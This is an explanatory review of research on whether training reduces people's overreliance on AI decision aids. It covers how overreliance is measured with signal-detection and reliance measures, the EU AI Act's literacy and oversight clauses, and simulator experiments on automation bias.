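# Does training reduce overreliance on AI decision-support systems?

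## What overreliance is and what training is meant to change

Overreliance on a decision aid means accepting its advice when the advice is wrong. A decision aid, or decision-support system, is any system that advises a person who makes the final decision, such as a cockpit alert, a program that marks suspicious spots on a scan, or a chatbot. In 2023, lawyers filed a court brief that cited six nonexistent cases. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, had made up the citations, and the lawyers had not noticed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use the filing to argue that skilled professionals also accept plausible errors, especially when they lack the time to check or have had little education about where these systems go wrong.

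Overreliance caused by lack of knowledge needs a different remedy from overreliance caused by lack of time. A lawyer who didn't know that language models can invent cases might have checked the citations after ten minutes of teaching, but one who knew this and was late for a deadline needed time more than teaching. Hospitals, courts and legislators tend to choose training in both situations, presumably because it is cheap and doesn't require changing the decision aid or the workload. Researchers have tested whether training reduces overreliance among people in simulators, physicians and judges.

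Overreliance appears in incident records. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database and counted a report as overreliance when three language models all labelled it that way. The yearly number of these reports rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all reports. But people report only some incidents, so the count can't be used to calculate how often overreliance occurs in ordinary work. Measuring that rate requires experiments in which researchers know beforehand which advice is wrong.

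### The terms

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a state of mind. A physician who distrusts a program may still accept its reading to save time at the end of a long shift. A course that lowers people's trust in AI on a questionnaire may therefore not change how many of the AI's errors they accept. To measure the effect of training on overreliance, researchers have to look at decisions. They mix wrong advice with right advice and record the share of the wrong advice that people accept.

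Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, and researchers measure it as the share of correct advice rejected. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. It requires discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong. A radiologist who dismisses everything a program marks never overrelies on it but also gets no benefit from it. Training that makes people reject more advice of every kind, without improving their discrimination, produces blanket scepticism.

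Much overreliance stems from automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for and weighing of information. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experimental studies of this tendency and describes two errors that result from it. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as the lawyers did. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a program marks nothing on a scan and the radiologist overlooks a visible tumour. Omission errors are hard to train against because a warning to double-check every recommendation does not prompt the radiologist to check a scan on which the program has marked nothing.

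Complacency is checking an aid less often than its reliability warrants. Researchers disagree about whether it differs from automation bias, and Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably. The distinction is worth keeping for questions about training because, as Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Check the box!*, some users look up the information they need and then follow the wrong advice anyway. Training that eliminated complacency would not by itself get these users to act on what they found.

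### Why people accept wrong advice

Four accounts dominate the literature. They are compatible with one another, but they leave very different amounts for training to do.

Because attention is limited, people with a heavier workload shift it to the tasks that the aid does not cover and take longer to notice the aid's errors. In earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise, automation bias also appeared in people with a single task, and it was more closely related to mental load than to the number of tasks. Practice can make checking routine so that it takes less attention, and instruction can teach people which few items to check again, but training cannot reduce the number of patients. Training may therefore help less on a busy ward than in a laboratory study where participants have one task and plenty of time.

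Checking also takes effort, which people try to limit. Romeo and Conti report from earlier work that the harder it is to verify that an aid is right, the more likely people are to trust it unduly. A lawyer can look up a citation in a database within minutes, but a judge has no record against which to check a defendant's risk score for reoffending, because the score predicts something that has not happened yet. Training can teach faster checks where checks exist and correct a false idea of how often checking is useful, but it cannot supply evidence that nobody has.

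Skipping a check can also be reasonable. Suppose an aid is right 99 times in 100 and a check takes ten minutes. A person who checks everything spends nearly 17 hours for each error found, which may be well worth it for a cancer diagnosis but absurd for a product recommendation. If people overrely on aids mainly because checking takes time and effort, a good course has to change which advice they check, more than how much they check overall.

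People also learn to trust an aid that is usually right, and they stop checking it. Romeo and Conti name reliability as the strongest influence on trust and point out that, paradoxically, more accurate aids make automation bias more likely because users trust them more. This habit probably reinforces itself, since people who do not check seldom find out that they accepted an error. Language models can write just as fluently and confidently when the content is false, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users take this fluency and confidence as signs of reliability.

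Training seems to have the most scope to help here, because the problem is a wrong estimate of how often and where the aid fails, which teachers can correct with facts or examples. But they can also overcorrect. According to Romeo and Conti, failures, especially the first, can badly erode trust, so a learner who has just seen an aid fail may discount its good advice too. Months of further correct answers are also likely to weaken whatever the training achieves.

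The remaining explanation is social. People who share a job with others often feel less answerable for the result, and the same can happen when they share it with a machine. Employers can make this worse. Ibrahim and colleagues note that an organisation that treats an AI system as authoritative signals to its staff that oversight is unnecessary. Kupfer and colleagues tested whether reminding people of their responsibility helps. Their participants chose among job applicants using a dashboard on which an AI system summarised the applicants' data. Beforehand, they received general information, information about possible system errors, or a reminder of their own responsibility. Participants who had read about system errors checked more and rated their own decisions as better, but the reminder of responsibility had neither effect.

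Across the experiment, participants who checked more also picked more suitable applicants, though this correlation may partly reflect who was conscientious to begin with. The result on responsibility is harder to explain, because responsibility for performance or accuracy did reduce automation bias in flight simulations that Kupfer and colleagues cite. Perhaps reading a sentence about responsibility has a different effect from having to answer to someone for the outcome. A course can include such a sentence, but only an employer, a regulator or a court can make people answerable for outcomes.

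Reliance also varies with the user. In earlier research that Romeo and Conti summarise, a general disposition to trust was the user characteristic that most strongly increased reliance. Confidence in one's own decision lowered it, and experience could help but did not fully protect anyone from overreliance. Teachers can do little about disposition, but they may be able to raise well-founded confidence by teaching the underlying job better, which is also training, though not about AI.

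### Four kinds of training

Lessons in AI literacy cover how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them, and are meant to change what people believe about the aid. For the lawyers, the relevant lesson would have been that a language model generates plausible text, which can include a plausible citation to a case that never existed. Such a lesson gives people a reason to check, but it doesn't show them which citation in a long brief is false. It may also make some people so distrustful that they stop using the tool.

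Instructions or warnings to verify take less time. A manager might tell staff to compare each recommendation with the file, or staff might see a notice next to the advice that lists its limits, such as the written warnings that accompany risk scores in Wisconsin courts. The briefings that Kupfer and colleagues gave their participants are another example. Warnings are meant to reduce complacency and strengthen people's sense of responsibility. They don't make checking any easier, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day.

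In practice with errors, learners use the aid and encounter its mistakes before anything real is at stake. Someone has to reveal the mistakes, otherwise learners accept the wrong advice and trust the aid even more. The method changes learned trust through experience, which is how people acquired that trust. Kupfer and colleagues summarise studies with process-control tasks in which participants who had encountered errors during training relied less on the aid later. This doesn't show that they relied on it appropriately, because they may also have rejected more good advice, which researchers have to measure separately.

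Instruction in procedures for one tool is the most concrete kind of training. A radiologist might learn what the program's percentage means, which scans it reads badly and when to ask a colleague for a second reading. This addresses attention and the effort of checking, because following a fixed routine is quicker than working out each time what to verify. Its likely weakness is transfer, meaning whether the effects of training carry over to another task, tool, profession or later date. A routine that fits one program closely may not fit the next version.

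Real courses mix these kinds of training. A hospital's course might contain a lecture on machine learning, a reminder to check and an hour on the hospital's own system. If its physicians then accept fewer errors, nobody can tell which part caused the improvement unless researchers gave different parts to different groups. Even a clear success would not show that training is the best remedy. Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that engaging users is the most promising place to intervene, and they propose designing AI systems' explanations so that users have to think and verify for themselves.

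### What European law requires

The answer matters legally in the European Union, because two articles of the AI Act, its general regulation on AI, concern what people know about AI and about their own reliance on it. Article 4 originally required providers (the developers of AI systems) and deployers (the organisations that use them) to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this with a softer duty, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Lawmakers gave the burden on smaller firms as one reason for the change. Article 14, on human oversight,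 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware that they may follow the output automatically or trust it too far. This clause on automation bias is unchanged in the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Legal scholars argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Neither article sets a target for the share of wrong advice that people accept. Both rest on the lawmakers' expectation that people who know more will rely on AI more sensibly. If that expectation is mistaken, an organisation could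 meet its duties in full while its staff accepted as many wrong recommendations as before.

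## How the effect of training is measured

A group can accept less wrong advice than before and still make worse decisions, so comparing how much wrong advice trained and untrained people accept is not enough to show that training works.

### Shares of advice accepted and rejected

Overreliance and underreliance are both shares, with different denominators:

$$\text{overreliance} = \frac{\text{wrong advice accepted}}{\text{all wrong advice given}}$$

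$$\text{underreliance} = \frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{all right advice given}}$$

Someone who rejects all of an AI's advice has an overreliance of zero, so researchers need to report underreliance as well as overreliance. Many don't report both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions. Thirteen used a measure of overreliance and only eight used a measure of underreliance, although some of the others covered both errors in a different way.

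Sixteen of the 22 experiments reported accuracy, the share of final decisions that were right. Accuracy is closer to what a hospital cares about, but it depends heavily on how often the aid is wrong. If the aid is nearly always right, people who accept all its advice will score well without judging any of it.

### Sensitivity and criterion

People may accept less wrong advice after training because of better discrimination or because of blanket scepticism. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, can separate these explanations. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice from AI. Their hit rate, H, is the share of right advice that people follow, and their false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice that people follow. When researchers count every case, F is the same number as overreliance,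 and H is 1 minus underreliance. Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate has a d′ of 0, and someone who accepts 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice has a d′ of about 2. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means a lean towards rejecting it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act, also uses these equal-variance formulas. They assume that right and wrong advice vary equally in how convincing they look, which may not hold for a particular aid.

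The formulas also break down when a share is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This happens often if each participant sees only a few errors. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does this when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. A participant who accepted none of three wrong recommendations would then get a false-alarm rate of 0.125. With so few cases, the correction strongly affects that person's d′, so one participant's score means little.

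### A worked example

Suppose a yes/no task has 100 cases, and the aid is right on 70 and wrong on 30. Because there are only two answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the case right. The table compares untrained users with users after two imaginary courses.

| | Untrained | After a course that causes blanket scepticism | After a course that improves discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 70) | 60 | 50 | 62 |
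| Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| Overreliance | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Underreliance | 14% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 65 | 83 |
| d′ | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.73 |
| c | −0.66 | −0.28 | −0.34 |

Researchers who reported only overreliance would count both courses as successes. But the sceptical group makes seven more mistakes than the untrained group, and would have done better by accepting every recommendation, which gives 70 correct decisions. The criterion rises in both groups, so it doesn't distinguish the courses either. Underreliance, accuracy and d′ all get worse after the sceptical group's course and better after the other. Accuracy and d′ each cover both kinds of error, but only accuracy depends on how often the aid is wrong.

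The sceptical group accepts three fewer wrong recommendations but also rejects ten more right ones, so the course helps overall only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true for a lawyer, since citing an invented case is usually much worse than leaving out a real one. It is less plausible for a radiologist, because rejecting a correct mark on a tumour can be as harmful as following a wrong all-clear.

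People can raise their d′ by getting better at the task itself, without getting better at judging advice. Someone who never looks at the aid and gets 80% of cases right will agree with about 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, for a d′ of 1.68. The gain in the last column of the table could therefore come from a course that taught the task and nothing about AI. This may not matter to an employer, but it does matter when testing whether lessons about AI work.

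### What people thought before they saw the advice

Researchers can separate the two abilities by asking users for an answer before showing them the advice, then letting them revise it. Suppose that, before seeing the advice, the untrained users in the example made the same mistake as the aid on 10 of the 30 cases with wrong advice. They answered the other 20 correctly at first, but switched to the aid's wrong answer on 8 of them. Their overreliance is still 60% (18 of 30), but they abandoned a correct answer in only 8 of 20 cases (40%).

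Two measures use this information. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which people switch to the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which people keep their answer, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis call this approach the appropriateness view, and 10 of their 22 experiments follow it. Another 10 follow the traditional view, which uses only the advice and the final decision. The remaining two follow the dominance view, which is based on whether the aid's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

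"Overreliance" can therefore refer to different measures. The appendix to the review defines it as the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones, divided by the number of initial disagreements with the aid. If the users in the example had also started out disagreeing with 20 of the right recommendations, their overreliance by this definition would be 8 of 40, or 20%, instead of 60%. Readers can't compare rates from two training studies without knowing how each was calculated.

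Measures of the two errors can also move in opposite directions in the same experiment. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations containing examples accepted good advice more often than those who saw explanations listing the features behind the advice (higher relative AI reliance). However, they resisted bad advice less often than participants who saw no explanation (lower relative self-reliance). A researcher using only one of these measures would have seen either a clear benefit or a clear harm.

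A single score that combines following right advice with overriding wrong advice can rise even if people get no better at telling the two apart. When most of the advice is right, following all of it a little more often raises the score. In the two comparisons in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following advice was no different for right and wrong advice.

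Berger and colleagues used people's initial answers to find out whether they more often rely on AI too much or too little. They analysed over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest. When people disagreed with an aid that was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When they disagreed with an aid that was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong and, overall, rely on AI too little. A course that made such people warier would worsen their underreliance.

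This finding may not carry over to workplaces where the aid shows its output before the user has formed a view, as many do. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, and people who have committed to an answer are probably more inclined to defend it. The literature may therefore understate how much people overrely when the advice comes first.

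### Numerical estimates and chatbots

Many aids give a number, such as a dose or a probability, that people can follow part of the way. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

Weight of advice is the change from a person's first estimate to their final one, divided by the difference between the advice and the first estimate. Raees and Papangelis's appendix inverts this fraction. If a physician first estimates a lesion at 20 millimetres, the aid suggests 30 and she settles on 25, the weight is 0.5. Whether that was sensible depends on the lesion's true size. If it is 30 millimetres, she should have moved further, and if it is 20, she should have ignored the aid. An average over all cases shows how much influence the aid had, but researchers studying overreliance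 have to calculate it separately for right and wrong advice. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

Two simpler measures have similar limits. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the aid's advice, so it includes cases where the person would have reached the same answer alone. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which people change to the aid's answer. It excludes those cases but counts switches to right and wrong answers alike.

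These formulas are hard to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may accept a chatbot's argument but not its recommendation, or the general direction of a text but not a particular claim, and that a chatbot's influence can build up over many messages. They propose comparing the user's draft with the final text, tracking how reliance changes from message to message, and recording whether users open the sources. For a legal brief, researchers could treat each citation, real or invented, as a separate piece of advice, then easily calculate the shares of right and wrong advice that users accepted. Advice about a career or a relationship often has no right answer to compare it with, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at whether users reached their goals.

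### Which outcomes count for most

Studies of training measure knowledge, self-reported trust or intention, checking behaviour, decisions on planted errors, and results at work, listed here from weakest to strongest evidence about overreliance.

Knowledge tests measure whether people learned what the course taught, not whether they will apply it under a deadline. Trained people also have an advantage on a test of what they have just heard. The tests are still useful when a course fails to change decisions, because they help to show whether people didn't learn the lesson or learned it but didn't apply it.

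Self-reports of trust or intention are easy to collect, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included some subjective rating. They conclude that such ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425, or about 18% of the variation). Even if the correlation were perfect, stated reliance would indicate only how much advice people accept, not whether they accept the right advice.

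Complacency is difficult to measure by questionnaire. The standard questionnaire, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, covers attitudes to particular machines, such as whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a bank teller. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, gave 12 of the scale's 16 items to 475 online workers and found that neither the original four-part structure nor a single overall score fitted the answers well. They wrote ten new items, which formed two scales, one on using automation to lighten a heavy workload and the other on whether it is worth monitoring automation when busy.

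Merritt and colleagues then asked participants how often they would monitor automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car with a lot to do. Only the monitoring scale usefully predicted the answers, and people who thought monitoring a waste of time expected to do less of it. But this compares one questionnaire with another, and Merritt and colleagues note that hypothetical behaviour does not always match actual behaviour. The scale is also better suited to finding people at risk than to evaluating a course, because it measures a general tendency and because most people will know which answers the teacher wants after an hour of hearing that monitoring matters.

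Checking behaviour is harder to fake. Researchers can record eye movements, clicks on sources or requests for the original file. Merritt and colleagues cite studies in which operators who missed an automation failure had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. They also cite two failed attempts to cure complacency by moving the monitoring task to the centre of the screen, which suggests that people can look at something without attending to it. Checking also does not guarantee a better decision, since some people check and still follow the wrong advice.

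Decisions on planted errors are the most useful outcome for most purposes, because researchers know the right answer and can compare groups on identical cases. But the results are less convincing when the simulation is unrealistic. Twenty of the 22 reviewed experiments used crowd workers or other laypeople, and seven used a simulated AI system. An experiment on hotel reviews with paid volunteers gives little idea of how a tired physician will respond to a wrong diagnosis from an AI system.

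Results at work, such as missed diagnoses or reversed judgments, are closest to what hospitals and courts want to improve, but they are the hardest to interpret. A good aid rarely makes errors, those errors may go undiscovered for years, and changes in staffing or software can affect the results at the same time as the training. A trial that measured both how people respond to planted errors and their later results at work would be much more informative than a trial that measured only one of them.

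### What a sound test needs

A convincing test of training has at least five features:

- An untrained control arm. People's trust in an aid changes as they use it, so a comparison of the same people before and after a course mixes the effect of the course with that of practice. Ideally the control group gets an unrelated lesson of the same length, since any session on decisions may make people more careful for an afternoon.
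- Both right and wrong advice. With only wrong advice, blanket scepticism and better discrimination look identical.
- Errors at a realistic rate, close to that of the aid people will use.
- A delayed test, weeks or months later, to see whether the effect lasts.
- A new task or tool, to see whether the effect carries over.

*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a trial with most of these features. Researchers randomly assigned 24 classes of vocational students in Chongqing, China, with 480 students in total, to four groups. Over four weekly 45-minute sessions, the groups had access to a generative AI system, a step-by-step procedure for making decisions, both or neither. Students then took two tests without support, one after a few days and the other later. To test reliance, the researchers gave the two groups that had used AI the same advice, some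 of it correct and the rest with faults such as a factual error or a missing constraint.

Two problems weaken this otherwise well-designed trial. The researchers registered it only after completing it, so readers cannot rule out that the data influenced the choice of main outcomes, although according to the entry an internal plan specified them. Students also dropped out unevenly. Of the 120 who had learned the procedure with AI, 114 took the reliance test, compared with 103 of the 120 who had used AI without the procedure. If the missing students were mostly the less careful ones, the comparison group's score is too high and the trial understates the benefit of the procedure. The entry gives no results.

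### Why the rate of planted errors matters

Experimenters often make the aid much less accurate than any a hospital would buy, because they need many errors to estimate how often each participant follows wrong advice. If an aid is wrong 2 times in 100, a participant who works through 50 cases will see only one error on average, which is far too few.

The number of errors researchers plant in an aid's advice can determine whether the same sceptical behaviour looks like a success or a failure. Suppose the people in the worked example accepted correct and wrong advice at the same rates as before, but the aid was wrong on 2 cases in 100. Untrained users would then make about 85 correct decisions and the sceptical group about 71, so the loss from scepticism would double from 7 to 14. If the aid were wrong on 70 cases in 100, the sceptical group would do better, with 56 correct decisions to 54.

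In reality the shares would probably change too, because people find rare things less often. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe earlier experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage, in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% when researchers only made targets rarer. Observers became more willing to say that no target was there, but their ability to see targets stayed much the same. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* summarises a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and security officers also showed the effect.

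A good aid also rarely gives a wrong recommendation. The effect may differ in size between judging advice and searching an image, but people who see an error in every third case will probably watch for errors more closely than they would at work. Both trained and untrained people would then show less overreliance in the laboratory than at work, and a course might seem unnecessary when it isn't.

Feedback can make people miss more or fewer rare targets. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people became less willing to report rare targets only when they learned after each case whether they had been right. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven attempts to help people find rare targets worked. That attempt inserted short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also produced more false alarms.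 Training that exposes people to many AI errors in a short time may similarly make them reject more of the AI's advice, both wrong and right.

Researchers can reduce the distortion from unrealistic error rates by planting errors at two rates, one of them close to the real aid's. They need to recruit enough people that the few errors at the lower rate still add up to a usable sample. They can then calculate accuracy at the real rate from the shares of right and wrong advice that people accepted at the lower rate.

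## Simulator experiments with operators of conventional aids

In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA began testing training against automation bias. The aids they used monitored a few instruments and announced what the operator should do next. The simulators' gauges and maps always showed the true state of the system, so participants could catch every planted error by looking at the screen. Few people who work with a hospital program or a risk score can check it so easily, so training had a better chance of working in these experiments than it would in most jobs.

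In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka first measured how an aid affects vigilance, before testing any training. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half had an aid that announced these events, but it missed 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6.

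Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, although they knew that the aid could err and the gauges could not. The aid still improved overall performance, as students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

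On average, these students guessed that 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. They relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy, so a lesson telling them that it sometimes fails would have added little to what they already believed. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

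### Telling people about automation bias

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then compared three ways of preparing people for the same task. They recruited 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs as pilot and co-pilot, and told them all that the aid was reliable but imperfect. The can-verify group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and the must-verify group learned that they had to. The bias-lesson group also had to verify, and the experimenters told them that people tend to rely too much on such aids. They described omission and commission errors to this group and explained how to prevent both by watching the gauges even when the aid announced nothing and by checking each instruction. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

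On average, the can-verify group followed 3.84 of 6 wrong instructions (64%), the must-verify group 3.31 (55%) and the bias-lesson group 2.59 (43%). The lesson reduced overreliance by about a third compared with the can-verify instructions. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member made a difference.

The evidence for the lesson is weaker than the NASA report suggests. Skitka gives an F (a comparison of the differences between groups with the variation within them) of 12.80 for the effect of training, but the report's averages and standard deviations give about 3.8, assuming 32 crews in each group. On that calculation, the lesson's advantage over the can-verify instructions is still statistically significant, but its advantage over the must-verify instructions is not, although Skitka reports that it is. It is therefore uncertain whether explaining automation bias achieves more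 than ordering people to check.

None of the three preparations changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. If the lesson had cut omission errors by a third, as it did commission errors, the difference would have been about 0.6 errors, which an experiment with 32 crews in each group would miss roughly three times in four.

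Skitka compares the groups only on the planted errors, so the students who heard the lesson may also have ignored more correct instructions. This is less of a worry than in most experiments, because anyone who looked at the right gauge could confirm a correct instruction. A bigger limitation is that the students started the task straight after the lesson and a short practice session. Nobody tested whether they would remember the lesson a week later or apply it to a different aid.

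Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted among pilots flying in two-person crews in a companion simulation at NASA Ames. The simulation had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it could not show whether a second crew member reduces the bias. Finding the bias in pilots does not settle whether training would reduce it, either.

### Meeting the aid's failures in training

Instructors can also let learners see an aid fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared this with a warning alone. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, the aid normally raised an alarm, displayed a diagnosis and suggested a repair. Students could verify the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the past four minutes. Each click revealed the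 information for only ten seconds, so the researchers could record what each student had looked at.

All the students were told that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they noticed. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

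When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had received only the warning overlooked it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. These percentages are consistent with 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. The students who had experienced misses in training also checked the system more often while no alarm was on, with 19 clicks a minute compared with 14. But when the aid missed another fault, the groups did about equally well: 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others overlooked it. The warned students had apparently learned from a single miss in the test what the others had learned in training. Experiencing misses in training therefore spared students roughly one error, which matters a great deal in a spacecraft but perhaps not in a job where a first error does little harm.

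Experiencing misses by the aid did not reduce commission errors. When the aid gave its false diagnosis, 74% of all students ordered the wrong repair, with about equal numbers from each group. Before that, both groups had looked at only about 60% of the information they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses. Most of those who ordered the wrong repair had checked incompletely, but 20% had looked at everything they needed and followed the aid anyway. Bahner and colleagues relate this to a 2001 paper on aircrews by Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell, who distinguished commission errors caused by not checking from those caused by deciding badly after checking.

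Training with false diagnoses had the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, the aid misdiagnosed faults during training but did not miss any. Participants later verified its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had received only a warning, but they checked the system no more often when the aid reported no fault. People seem to learn which function of an aid fails and keep trusting the others. Bahner and colleagues conclude that a course should include failures of every function of the aid, which would be hard for a tool with many functions.

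*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested whether experiencing a false diagnosis also reduces commission errors. The 88 engineering students had already passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand and were warned to cross-check the aid. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Of the 44 students who had seen the early error, 2 accepted the final wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with 9 of the other 44 (20.4%).

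This is the best evidence from these simulators that experience with failures reduces overreliance, but it depends on very few people. If two of the nine had noticed the error, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. The benefit also came almost entirely from students who had seen only 5 correct diagnoses. Of these, none of the 22 with early experience of an error accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 6 of the 22 without it. After 20 correct diagnoses, 2 students with that experience and 3 without it accepted the wrong one. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, and the groups are too small to show whether the benefit lasts.

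The students' checking was more stable. Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had met an early error looked at 97.4% of the information needed to verify correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this gap did not close. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the error and recovered slowly. However, 5 of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information needed to check it, and 4 of those 5 seemed not to have properly taken it in.

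In another process-control experiment, researchers trained 45 people for three and a half hours and gave them a three-hour test a week later. Participants trained with an aid that was always right, one that sometimes missed faults, or one that sometimes misdiagnosed them. Those who had trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the aid gave a false diagnosis in the test. This agrees with the finding that experiencing misses does not protect people from commission errors. The training also produced different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the test.

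### Does training reduce only commission errors?

A common summary of this literature is that training reduces commission errors but not omission errors. It comes from the abstract of the experiment in which Skitka and colleagues taught students about automation bias. Some later descriptions are even less precise. Kupfer and colleagues, for example, write that the students who had learned about the bias performed better than the control group, but do not mention that their omission errors did not fall.

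The summary fits that experiment but not the others. Bahner and colleagues found the reverse, with fewer omission errors and no change in commission errors, because their students had encountered missed faults in training. Reichenbach and colleagues reduced commission errors by including a false diagnosis in training. Together, the simulator experiments suggest that people become more careful about the kind of failure they have experienced. A lesson that describes both missed faults and false diagnoses may still reduce commission errors more than omission errors, because a missed fault gives people no cue to check.

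Practice alone may also fail to make people notice faults that an aid misses. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. The students who had experienced an aid missing faults did scan more, but they practised for hours on a single system and received feedback on the faults they had missed themselves. An hour's talk about AI probably wouldn't have the same effect.

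The samples are too small for a firmer conclusion. The claim that omission errors are hard to reduce through training depends on comparisons between groups of about 32 crews, and the evidence against it comes from the 23 students left after Bahner and colleagues excluded one. Most of the participants were students who had never used the aid. Operators with years of experience may already have met most of an aid's typical failures, or they may have stopped looking for failures.

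### Explaining what an aid takes into account

The experiments above all tried to make people question an aid more, but students in a ship simulator rejected too much good advice. The usual rule for avoiding a collision was to turn right and pass behind the other ship. The aid sometimes recommended turning left because this was safer, and students often refused. In an earlier version of the experiment, the aid had calculated only safety and efficiency, so students had reason to think that it did not take the rule into account.

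Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, added the rule against left turns to the aid's calculation. Before the task, they told 72 psychology students that the aid weighed safety, efficiency and the collision rules, and that it was reliable but imperfect. It gave the right advice on 28 of the 32 occasions when a turn was necessary. The students accepted 72% of the correct advice to turn, while participants in the earlier experiment had followed 66% of the advice to turn. For left turns, the share rose from 48% to 61%. This makes sense, because if the aid has already counted the rule against a left turn and still recommends one, the other considerations must be strong.

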